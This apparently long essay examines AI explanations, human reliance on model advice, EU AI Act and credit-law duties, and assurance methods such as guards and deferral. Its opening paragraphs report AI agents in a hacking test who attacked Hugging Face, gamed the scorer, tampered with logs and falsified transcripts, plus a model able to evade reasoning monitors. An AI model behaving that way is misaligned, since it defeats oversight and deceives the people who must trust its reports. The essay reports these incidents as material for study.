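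In July 2026, agents at OpenAI that had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August report that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked.

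The agents' actions, as well as their messages, support this conclusion about their motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a method for cheating on every task. They then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept the results. Most of that work would have been unnecessary if they had only wanted answers.

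Still, the evidence has gaps. Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were falsified. A transcript can support an explanation only if investigators know it is authentic. They can best establish this by comparing it with records the agents could not alter.

The volume of text was another difficulty. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI models for much of the reading, according to beSpacific's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong quote its admission that one AI-written summary was substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. A model that did much of this reading had also played a minor part in the incident.

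AI readers can be inconsistent even when every technical check succeeds. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked language models to judge partial solutions to arithmetic problems. All the requests arrived and the responses had the right format, but repeated rankings correlated at only 0.40, far below the 0.90 the researchers had required in advance. The test was particularly hard because the candidates were often almost impossible to tell apart. Deciding whether an agent attacked a company should be easier, but an investigator who relies on AI summaries should at least repeat some readings and check the important ones herself.

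Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. This finding comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade them, and OpenAI says that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. But the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

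OpenAI's Astra model uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. The experts interviewed in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people cannot follow a model's reasoning at all.

According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measures monitorability by how much incriminating information about misbehaviour a model's written reasoning contains. This differs from faithfulness, because a reasoning trace can contain enough to alert a monitor and still give the wrong reason for an action. It can also give the right reason for a harmless decision and contain nothing incriminating.

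A trace counts as an explanation only if it supports a claim about what would have changed the result and someone has tested that claim. Suppose the lender uses a language model that writes "debts too high for this income" and then recommends refusal. That sentence is also the model's output, so the analyst has to test it. Because the answers may vary, she can run the application 100 times with the original debt figure and 100 times with a lower one. If refusals fall from 95 to 10, and changing an irrelevant detail has no such effect, she has good evidence that the stated reason was real. If refusals only fall to 94, she shouldn't give that reason in a letter.

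A different test shows whether the written reasoning affected the answer. The analyst replaces the sentence about debts with one about something else, lets the model continue, and sees whether its recommendation changes. The applicant doesn't need this test, because the sentence can correctly identify her debts as the reason even if the refusal was effectively settled before the model wrote it. The test matters more to people who monitor agents by reading their reasoning, because they rely on the text to reveal a decision before the agent acts.

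For the attack on Hugging Face, the equivalent of the debt test would be to give the agents the same tasks in a secure copy of the environment, tell them exactly how the scorer worked, and see whether they still tried to attack. METR's investigators could not do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either.

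## Experiments with people who rely on AI advice

METR's investigators had six days to examine the Hugging Face attack, but a doctor or loan officer may have only a few minutes to decide whether to accept a model's output. An organisation can give them two kinds of information to help. Reliability information indicates how likely the output is to be right, for example the model's confidence, its past accuracy, or a warning that the case is unlike those used to check the model. An explanation describes what the output depended on. Researchers have tested whether people decide better with reliability information, an explanation or neither.

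### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is people's attitude towards the model, agreement is how often their final decisions match its output, and decision accuracy is how often those decisions are right. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, finds that researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by observing what they do.

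People's trust in AI advice can rise without their decisions improving. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Malin Eiband and others in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A hospital would still need to know whether counterfactual explanations led to more correct diagnoses.

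Agreement can also be misleading. Suppose a person makes yes-or-no decisions and agrees with the model at the same rate $a$ whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$, her accuracy is

$$a\,p+(1-a)(1-p)$$

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to agree with a model whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right 87 percent of the time, raising her agreement from 60 to 80 percent raises her accuracy from 57 to 72 percent. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same change lowers her accuracy from 48 to 44 percent. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would look helpful in an experiment with a good model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so its experiment could not distinguish better judgement from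 more agreement, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Confidence scores and local explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more, first alone and then by choosing between their own answer and the model's. Half also saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people. Some had to decide whether to use the model's answer without seeing it.

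Workers who saw the confidence score chose the model's answer more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80 percent. Those who did not see the score relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. The score therefore helped people judge when to rely on the model, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of SHAP contributions instead of the confidence score. Zhang and colleagues compared them with workers from the first experiment and found no improvement in accuracy or in when people relied on the AI. This is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because nine people are too few to rule out a useful effect and the researchers did not randomly assign them alongside the comparison groups.

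The confidence score probably failed to raise accuracy because the workers were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. Working alone, they were right 65 percent of the time, against 75 percent for the model on these cases. Even when low confidence gave them good reason to doubt the model's answer, their own answers were no better.

A loan officer who knows things the model doesn't could gain much more. Suppose half of her cases are high-confidence and half are low-confidence, with these accuracy rates:

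| Cases | Model | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 95% | 80% |
| Low confidence | 55% | 70% |
| All | 75% | 75% |

If she follows the model when its confidence is high and her own judgement when it is low, she will be right 82.5 percent of the time. She gains 7.5 percentage points without learning anything about how the model works, so she still could not tell a refused applicant what the estimate depended on.

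A single figure for past accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help a person judge which of the model's answers to accept. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51 percent of the time and the model 87 percent. Accuracy figures and explanations both made participants accept more of the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their decisions improved because the model was much more accurate than they were.

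Accuracy figures for particular groups would be more useful. If the model is right about 96 percent of salaried applicants but only 60 percent of seasonal workers, the officer knows to examine its estimates for seasonal workers. A warning that an input is unfamiliar could help similarly, especially when the model assigns high confidence to an estimate for a kind of applicant it has never processed. Zhang and colleagues did not test such warnings, so this is an inference from how people used confidence scores.

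### Random heat maps and the value of information

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the hotel-review experiment. Heat maps highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting contains no information about what the model relied on, so most of the benefit may have had another cause, such as the highlighting making people take the model's answer more seriously.

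They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations added little to the information people had already used in their judgements.

To estimate how much an explanation could help, Guo and colleagues use the value of information, which is the most that a signal $V$ can improve a decision. If $u(a,S)$ is the benefit of action $a$ when the true state is $S$, that value is

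$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,S)\mid V=v]\Bigr]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,S)]$$

In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it always scores 0.5. Suppose 40 percent of patients have the disease. Without more information, the doctor does best by ordering no biopsies, which scores 0.5 on average. If an X-ray divides patients into two equal groups with disease rates of 70 and 10 percent, she should order biopsies only for the first group. Her average is then (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so the X-ray is worth 0.1.

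Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds no value for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the model's output, if it can be worked out from them. Such a decision-maker knows how every combination of evidence relates to the true state, so the explanation only rearranges information she has. Explanations can still be useful to real doctors, who can overlook things in an X-ray. A confidence score is also redundant for the ideal decision-maker if she has all of the model's inputs, but it can still help real people.

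### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative single trial so far on whether explanations protect people from a bad model, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

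Each participant first judged two cases without AI, and average accuracy on these was 73.0 percent. They then judged three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw image explanations.

| Model and display | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
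|---|---|---|
| Standard, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw explanations, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a small harm. The trial is strong evidence that explanations of this kind do not reverse all of the loss of accuracy, because clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

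According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did highlight irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have understood this clue, or may have understood it but still not known the right diagnosis.

No group in the trial received the biased model's error rates for different kinds of patient, so the trial cannot show whether reliability information would have worked better. A warning that the model was often wrong about patients over 80 might have helped, but a confidence score might have made things worse, because a biased model can give high confidence scores to wrong answers.

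### Trials and meta-analyses from 2025 and 2026

Newer research supports the view that explanations add little on average, although their effects differ in some important ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. It measured effects as standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

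People who received predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI support by 0.52 standard deviations, in comparisons covering about 4,600 participants. The predictions alone could account for this difference, so it is weak evidence about the effect of explanations. People who received both did better than people who received only predictions by just 0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one percentage point.

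Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that might have selectively reported their results, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02.

Haag's comparison does not directly settle whether reliability information works better than explanations, because some of the groups without explanations saw confidence scores and others did not. One experiment described in the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) did compare individual explanations with confidence scores, and the explanations were not significantly better.

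The medical-imaging review describes a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent when they also had heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. All the neurosurgeons worked under the three conditions in that order, so practice could also have contributed to the gains.

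Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed decisions by 146 people on loan applications and 96 people on job applications. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw how much each feature of the application contributed, while others saw rules or a summary of how the model worked.

When the model was right, people's odds of deciding correctly were 2.83 times higher if its confidence was high rather than low, and 1.46 times higher if they saw feature contributions rather than rules or summaries. In the paper's regression, people who saw rules or summaries were right about 49 percent of the time when the model's confidence was low and 73 percent when it was high. People who saw feature contributions were right about 59 and 81 percent of the time.

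A person could be correct on those cases only by agreeing with the model, so these results measure agreement. The experiments also varied the level of confidence rather than whether people saw it. High-confidence applications may have been easier to judge.

The decisions where the model was wrong and had low confidence are more revealing, though there were only 133 of them. Feature contributions reduced copying of the wrong answer from about 28 to 11 percent among people who do not particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but copying rose from about 17 to 24 percent among those who do. The regression implies much higher copying rates for job applications, so the opposite directions of the effects are more informative than their exact sizes. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant, and this evidence does not justify a lender assigning explanations by personality.

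People do not always use accurate advice well when it comes without an explanation. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which a model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The model missed fewer cases than the dispatchers and recognised them sooner, but its unexplained alerts did not significantly increase the number of cases that dispatchers identified. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and many false alarms. The trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so we cannot tell how much each factor mattered. Telling dispatchers how often the alerts were correct might have been enough, without explaining each one.

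### The defence of post hoc explanations

Critics of post hoc explanations in medicine cite experiments in which the explanations increased over-reliance or made human decisions worse. Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations can still help under some conditions, even when they only approximate how a model works. Their main example is a study by Julian Senoner and others in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the model's predictions.

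Those radiologists followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. This pattern is better evidence than an overall rise in accuracy, because an explanation that only made people more willing to agree would not have had both effects.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite work by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, who found that explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. This ability is close to what a refused applicant needs, and an experiment that measures only correct decisions could miss the improvement. Haag's meta-analysis excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so the small average effect it found is not evidence against this benefit.

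On over-reliance, they reply that explanations from human experts can also be biased and make people overconfident. They suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as making doctors wait thirty seconds or record their own judgement before seeing the model's advice. These precautions seem sensible but may not be enough. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments always gave their own answer first, and the nine who saw explanations were still no better at choosing when to rely on the model.

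The defence refutes the claim that post hoc explanations never help. A small average effect is compatible with a large benefit for some radiologists. A hospital still has to find out whether its own doctors would benefit, using both cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. The comparison with human experts is also limited. An approximate explanation may help a doctor notice a lesion that she can then check herself, but a rejected applicant given an inaccurate reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

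### Auditors and engineers

A heat map that does not help a doctor diagnose one patient may still help an auditor find a fault in the model. A highlighted bone does not show the doctor what is wrong with the patient. But an auditor who sees bones highlighted in many X-rays can alter that part of the images and run the model again. If the output changes, she can recommend withdrawing the model without diagnosing anyone.

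The proof that explanations add nothing for an ideal decision-maker does not apply to this task, because it assumes that the explanation can be worked out from the model's input and output. An auditor who has only a refused application and the result may be unable to tell the income model from the postcode model, however well she reasons. She can tell them apart with an interventional attribution, which cannot be worked out from the application and the result alone.

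Doctors' poor results with heat maps also do not count against other structural methods, such as changing one input and rerunning the model. But researchers need to test separately whether structural evidence helps auditors. The study of dog-breed models by Adebayo and colleagues showed that people can miss a fault even when their task is to judge the model.

Guo and colleagues ran a small version of such a test. They trained two language classifiers, one of them on data that included toxic comments. They then tested whether explanations made from sparse autoencoder features helped a reviewer, the language model Qwen3-14B, identify which kind of classifier it was examining. Showing the most important feature did not improve accuracy, but showing three improved it by 2 percentage points and showing five by 4. They calculated that three features contained nearly all the useful information,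 so the reviewer did not use much of it. Human auditors might do better or worse.

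## Legal duties and safety cases for high-risk systems

The law requires organisations to collect some kinds of evidence. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Among the uses of AI it permits, the Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The lender's model is therefore high-risk, while a fraud model that blocks a customer's payments usually is not.

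The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

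A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an old opaque model without complying with the high-risk rules, but would have to comply if it introduced a new interpretable one. This gives lenders a reason to delay a replacement that would make refusals easier to explain.

### What the AI Act requires

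The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It places some on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Duty | What runtime figures can contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically throughout its life | A record of what happened and when | Why the model produced an output |
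| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it properly | Accuracy, known limits, results for particular groups | What a particular output depended on |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | Alarms, confidence scores, override rates | Whether staff understand an output well enough to overrule it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are at an appropriate level | Error rates and results of stress tests | Faults that no recorded case has activated |
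| 72 | The provider monitors performance after release | Most of the evidence | The causes of a failure |
| 86 | A person can get an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her | Background on how reliable the system is | The main elements of her decision |

Metrics supply most of what Articles 15 and 72 require. Under Article 15, providers must state a system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. But the article also requires protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and an error rate can be misleading evidence of that protection. In the Telegram experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues, accuracy rose as the attack got stronger.

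Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their Article 72 monitoring plans. This reduces paperwork, but it makes it easier for a provider to write a plan that covers accuracy and drift without requiring any check of the model's explanations.

Article 12 requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, but it specifies in detail what the logs must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A lender that logged only the time and result of each decision could not later explain a refusal. It would also need the full application as the model received it, the model version and the cut-off used for approval.

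Articles 13 and 14 are harder to pin down because both depend on what it means to interpret an output. A loan officer might interpret a default estimate of 22 percent correctly if she knows that about 22 in 100 such applicants default, which good calibration figures would support. Or she might have to know why this applicant got 22 percent when another got 5 percent. The first reading seems easier to defend for Article 13, which requires instructions to describe any features for explaining the output "where applicable". A provider whose model has no such features could argue that it has nothing to describe. The first reading fits Article 14 less well, because an officer who knows only how reliable the estimates are on average has little basis for overruling one of them.

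Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the lender for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In her case, those elements would include the estimate, the 15 percent cut-off and the effect of her debts. Performance figures would not answer her request. The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk.

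The Act does not generally require anyone to examine a model's internals. Market surveillance authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Outside certification bodies can get access to a trained model's parameters on similar terms, but they don't assess credit-scoring systems, whose providers assess their own compliance. The lender can probably meet Article 86 by rerunning the application with altered figures, without examining the model's internals.

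### Reasons for a refusal

EU data protection law already gives applicants a right to some information. The EU Court of Justice ruled on that right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and the word "actually" implies that it has to be faithful to the procedure used. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the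 disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means. A lender might try to avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal, but in 2023 the Court held that an agency's credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act should cover more of these cases, because it also applies to decisions that people make based on a system's output.

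In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender must either state them or tell her that she can request them. It cannot simply say that her score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation.

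The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the figures are these:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 points | 45 points | 50 points |
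| Time in job | 15 points | 30 points | 55 points |
| Payment record | 40 points | 40 points | 45 points |

Compared with people just above the cut-off, the applicant lost 25 points on debt and 15 on time in the job, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 30 points on debt and 40 on time in the job, which makes time in the job the main reason. Both lists of reasons accurately describe the scorecard. With an opaque model, the lender has no points to compare and must first use an attribution method, which adds the risk that the listed reasons are false.

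### Standards and certification

The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it follows the relevant harmonised standard, a technical standard that EU bodies write at the Commission's request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. A lender therefore has no harmonised standard to consult on how faithful an explanation must be.

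Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. Many had used explanation methods successfully to find errors and biases during development. Some thought the methods should count as one piece of evidence for certification, while others expected them to matter little. Almost all agreed that explainability could not truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and had ties to Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so their views may not be typical.

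Two of the experts described a problem that better metrics would not fix. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, and assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation tool can produce false evidence even when everyone involved is honest, so someone has to take responsibility for checking it, and a certifier may not have the expertise.

Another expert pointed out that software testers usually let one test case stand for a whole class of similar cases. This is risky with an opaque model, which may treat two very similar applications differently.

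Aviation regulators have described what they want in more detail. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational explainability" for information that helps pilots, controllers and other users understand how a system reached its result. The information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, and its timing and level of detail must suit the task. A pilot with ten seconds to respond to a warning may need one cause and a confidence level, while an accident investigator can spend months on the full record.

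EASA also places the monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence under explainability, in a separate category for developers and investigators. The guidance requires information about how the system reached a result, so a confidence score alone would not be enough, though the grouping could encourage people to treat monitoring as explanation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated text of the July amendment, aviation keeps its own certification procedures, but the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the EU's aviation regulation.

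### An assurance case for the lender

Engineers of critical systems combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. They start with the hazards, which for the lender include refusing people who would repay, lending to people who cannot, discriminating, and giving false reasons. The table covers four claims the lender might make in response.

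| Claim | Runtime evidence | Structural evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is available | Uptime of 99.97 percent, or about 13 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month | None needed | The service may be running on a simpler backup model |
| Error is within limits | Calibration, error rates by group, drift | Tests on kinds of applicant that the records lack | Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid |
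| This refusal rested on permitted factors | The logged application, model version and cut-off | Reruns that change debt, postcode and other fields, alone and together | Permitted fields can stand in for forbidden ones |
| The finding still holds after an update | Both versions' results on the same stored applications | The same altered applications, run on the new version | Future applicants may differ from the stored ones |

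Metrics can establish the claim about availability almost by themselves. The claim about error needs more evidence the rarer failures have to be. If a lender checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no serious processing errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the most critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the same calculation, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion demands without a failure.

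They consider much lower confidence acceptable for some systems that pose no immediate threat to life, such as those used for loan decisions. Statistically valid testing might then be enough if its assumptions hold, although they warn that typical AI benchmarks do not qualify.

A good explanation is not enough to support the claim about permitted factors. Suppose the analyst replaces the applicant's postcode with an average one and her estimated risk falls from 22 to 17 percent. She would still be refused, so a test that checked only whether the decision changed would miss the effect. Suppose also that with debts at 40 percent of income, her estimate would be 18 percent with her own postcode and 13 percent with the average one. Because of her postcode, she has to pay off more debt than someone elsewhere to get the same loan. The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved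 her with debts at 36 percent, but a letter containing only that information would hide the role of her postcode.

The analyst therefore has to test the factors that should not affect the decision as well as those that should. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a decision with race or gender assigned differently and comparing the results. This works only if the model receives those fields. A model that does not receive them may still use a stand-in such as a postcode, and the lender needs group statistics as well as reruns to detect this.

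The claims also depend on one another. The analyst's reruns are evidence about this refusal only if the log shows that the main model, not a backup, made it. The lender should not average the four claims into one score, because uptime of 99.97 percent cannot make up for missing evidence about permitted factors.

### Guards around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby propose the main alternative to explaining a model, which is to surround it with simpler components, or guards, that check it. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to justify confidence in the model directly, through careful training, testing and analysis.

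In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use automatic emergency braking as an example. A self-driving car may use an opaque model to interpret its camera images, while a separate system with a simple radar brakes if a collision is close. Engineers can verify the braking system for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour, without explaining the opaque model.

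Such a guard can brake for a false alarm, brake harder than necessary, or cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose an intermediate system between the main model and the guard. Suppose the main model recognises a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The guard would detect only an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment, but the intermediate system could have changed lanes earlier, just in case. The intermediate system may use machine learning too, because it only has to make emergencies rarer.

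The benefit depends on the layers failing in different situations. If the main model misses 1 hazard in 100 and the intermediate system misses 1 in 20, together they will miss about 1 in 2,000 if their failures are independent. If the intermediate system misses every hazard that the main model misses, it adds no protection. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to demonstrate how much a particular combination helps.

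A loan decision is also harder to guard than a car, because radar can detect an obstacle in the road while no instrument can detect that someone would have repaid a loan. The lender could block automatic approvals for people with debts above 60 percent of income, and automatic refusals for people with debts below 20 percent and a clean payment record. These rules would catch some absurd decisions, but the refused applicant has debts at 45 percent, so neither rule applies to her.

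Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a guard, separate from the system, that uses the system's explanations to check its decisions. The system might report that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher, and the guard would reject the decision if that reason violated the lender's policy. They warn that people can manipulate such counterfactual explanations, but add that in some applications it does not matter how a system produced a decision and its explanation, as long as both pass an independent check.

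That principle works well for a timetable or a piece of software, which a checker can examine directly, but less well for a credit refusal. If the model refused an applicant because of her postcode, a false explanation citing her income could still comply with the policy. The checker should rerun the application with the extra $5,000 and also with different postcodes. If the policy were precise enough to settle every application without such tests, the lender would not need the model. Guards can replace explanations when harm can be recognised from the output alone, as when a car is about to hit something, but for many credit refusals the guard would itself need structural evidence.

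### A joint certificate

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying predictions and explanations together. Their certificate records whether a system is operating in conditions where both have proved reliable, along with its coverage, its calibration, two measures of its explanations and a recommended action. It is valid only if

$$\text{coverage}\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad F\ge\tau_F,\qquad S\le L$$

Here $F$ is explanation fidelity, $S$ measures how much explanations change when inputs or conditions change, and $\tau_F$ and $L$ are limits the organisation sets. Each of the three tests can be wrong, so the method divides the permitted chance of error among them. With a total of 10 percent, it might allow 4 percent for coverage and 3 percent for each of the others. The chance that at least one test is wrong is then at most 10 percent, even if their errors are related.

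Requiring every test to pass is sensible, because good coverage cannot compensate for a changed explanation. But the experiments used a simpler version that calculated $F$ as $1-S$, so the two explanation tests were one test. The attacked Telegram classifiers passed this version.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. The proposal allows for limited, known kinds of change, but once the Telegram messages had drifted, the researchers could measure coverage only by using the true outcomes, which a lender may not have for years. A refused applicant could not learn from even a valid certificate why she was refused, since the explanation test in the experiments is about the model as a whole. The paper presents the certificate as the kind of credential that rules for high-risk AI require, but this is premature while most of the EU standards it would have to match remain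 unfinished.

### Deferring uncertain cases

The same paper proposes a monitor that estimates, without using true outcomes, when a model is becoming unreliable. The rank correlation between its readings and the error rate was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, where 1 would mean that both give the periods the same order.

Each correlation rests on only five periods, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Of those orders, 21 give a correlation of at least 0.60 and 5 give at least 0.90, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least as high as Telegram's about 18 percent of the time. The Telegram monitor also stopped rising after March, while the error rate rose from 27.5 percent that month to 34.6 percent in May. Someone who watched only the monitor might have thought the problem had levelled off.

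According to the paper, the monitor anticipates errors up to six years ahead. But the Reddit test covers 2019 to 2023, and the monitor assessed each year using that year's posts, so it is better described as tracking errors before anyone has labelled the outcomes. It is also unclear how much explanations contributed. The main text describes the monitor as combining input drift, explanation stability and uncertainty, but the supplementary table gives its value as average uncertainty alone.

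In another test the model answered only the cases that seemed safest.

| Cases the model answers | Error on Telegram | Error on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 32.4% |
| 70% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 18.9% | 23.4% |

These figures count errors only among the cases the model answered, so they do not measure how well the whole process would work. Out of 1,000 Telegram messages, the model would get 292 wrong if it answered them all. If it answered 700 and deferred 300 to people, it would get about 160 wrong, so the deferred messages would account for the other 132 or so errors. People would improve the overall result only if they got fewer than 44 percent of the deferred messages wrong. If they got 20 percent wrong, the overall error rate would fall to about 22 percent.

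Deferral could be a useful compromise for a lender, much like the health insurer's arrangement that Buijsman describes. But some of the model's high-confidence decisions would still be refusals, and those applicants would need explanations too.

Deferral does not always require structural evidence. Shakhovska and colleagues reanalysed satellite data on 17 bridges near Kyiv exposed to fighting, and a simple rule classified ten as damaged. A data-quality grade was enough to identify two of those verdicts as relying on poor data from before the fighting. The researchers would send engineers to inspect these two bridges before accepting the verdicts. The example doesn't show whether the two verdicts were wrong, and 17 bridges are too few to estimate how well the method works.

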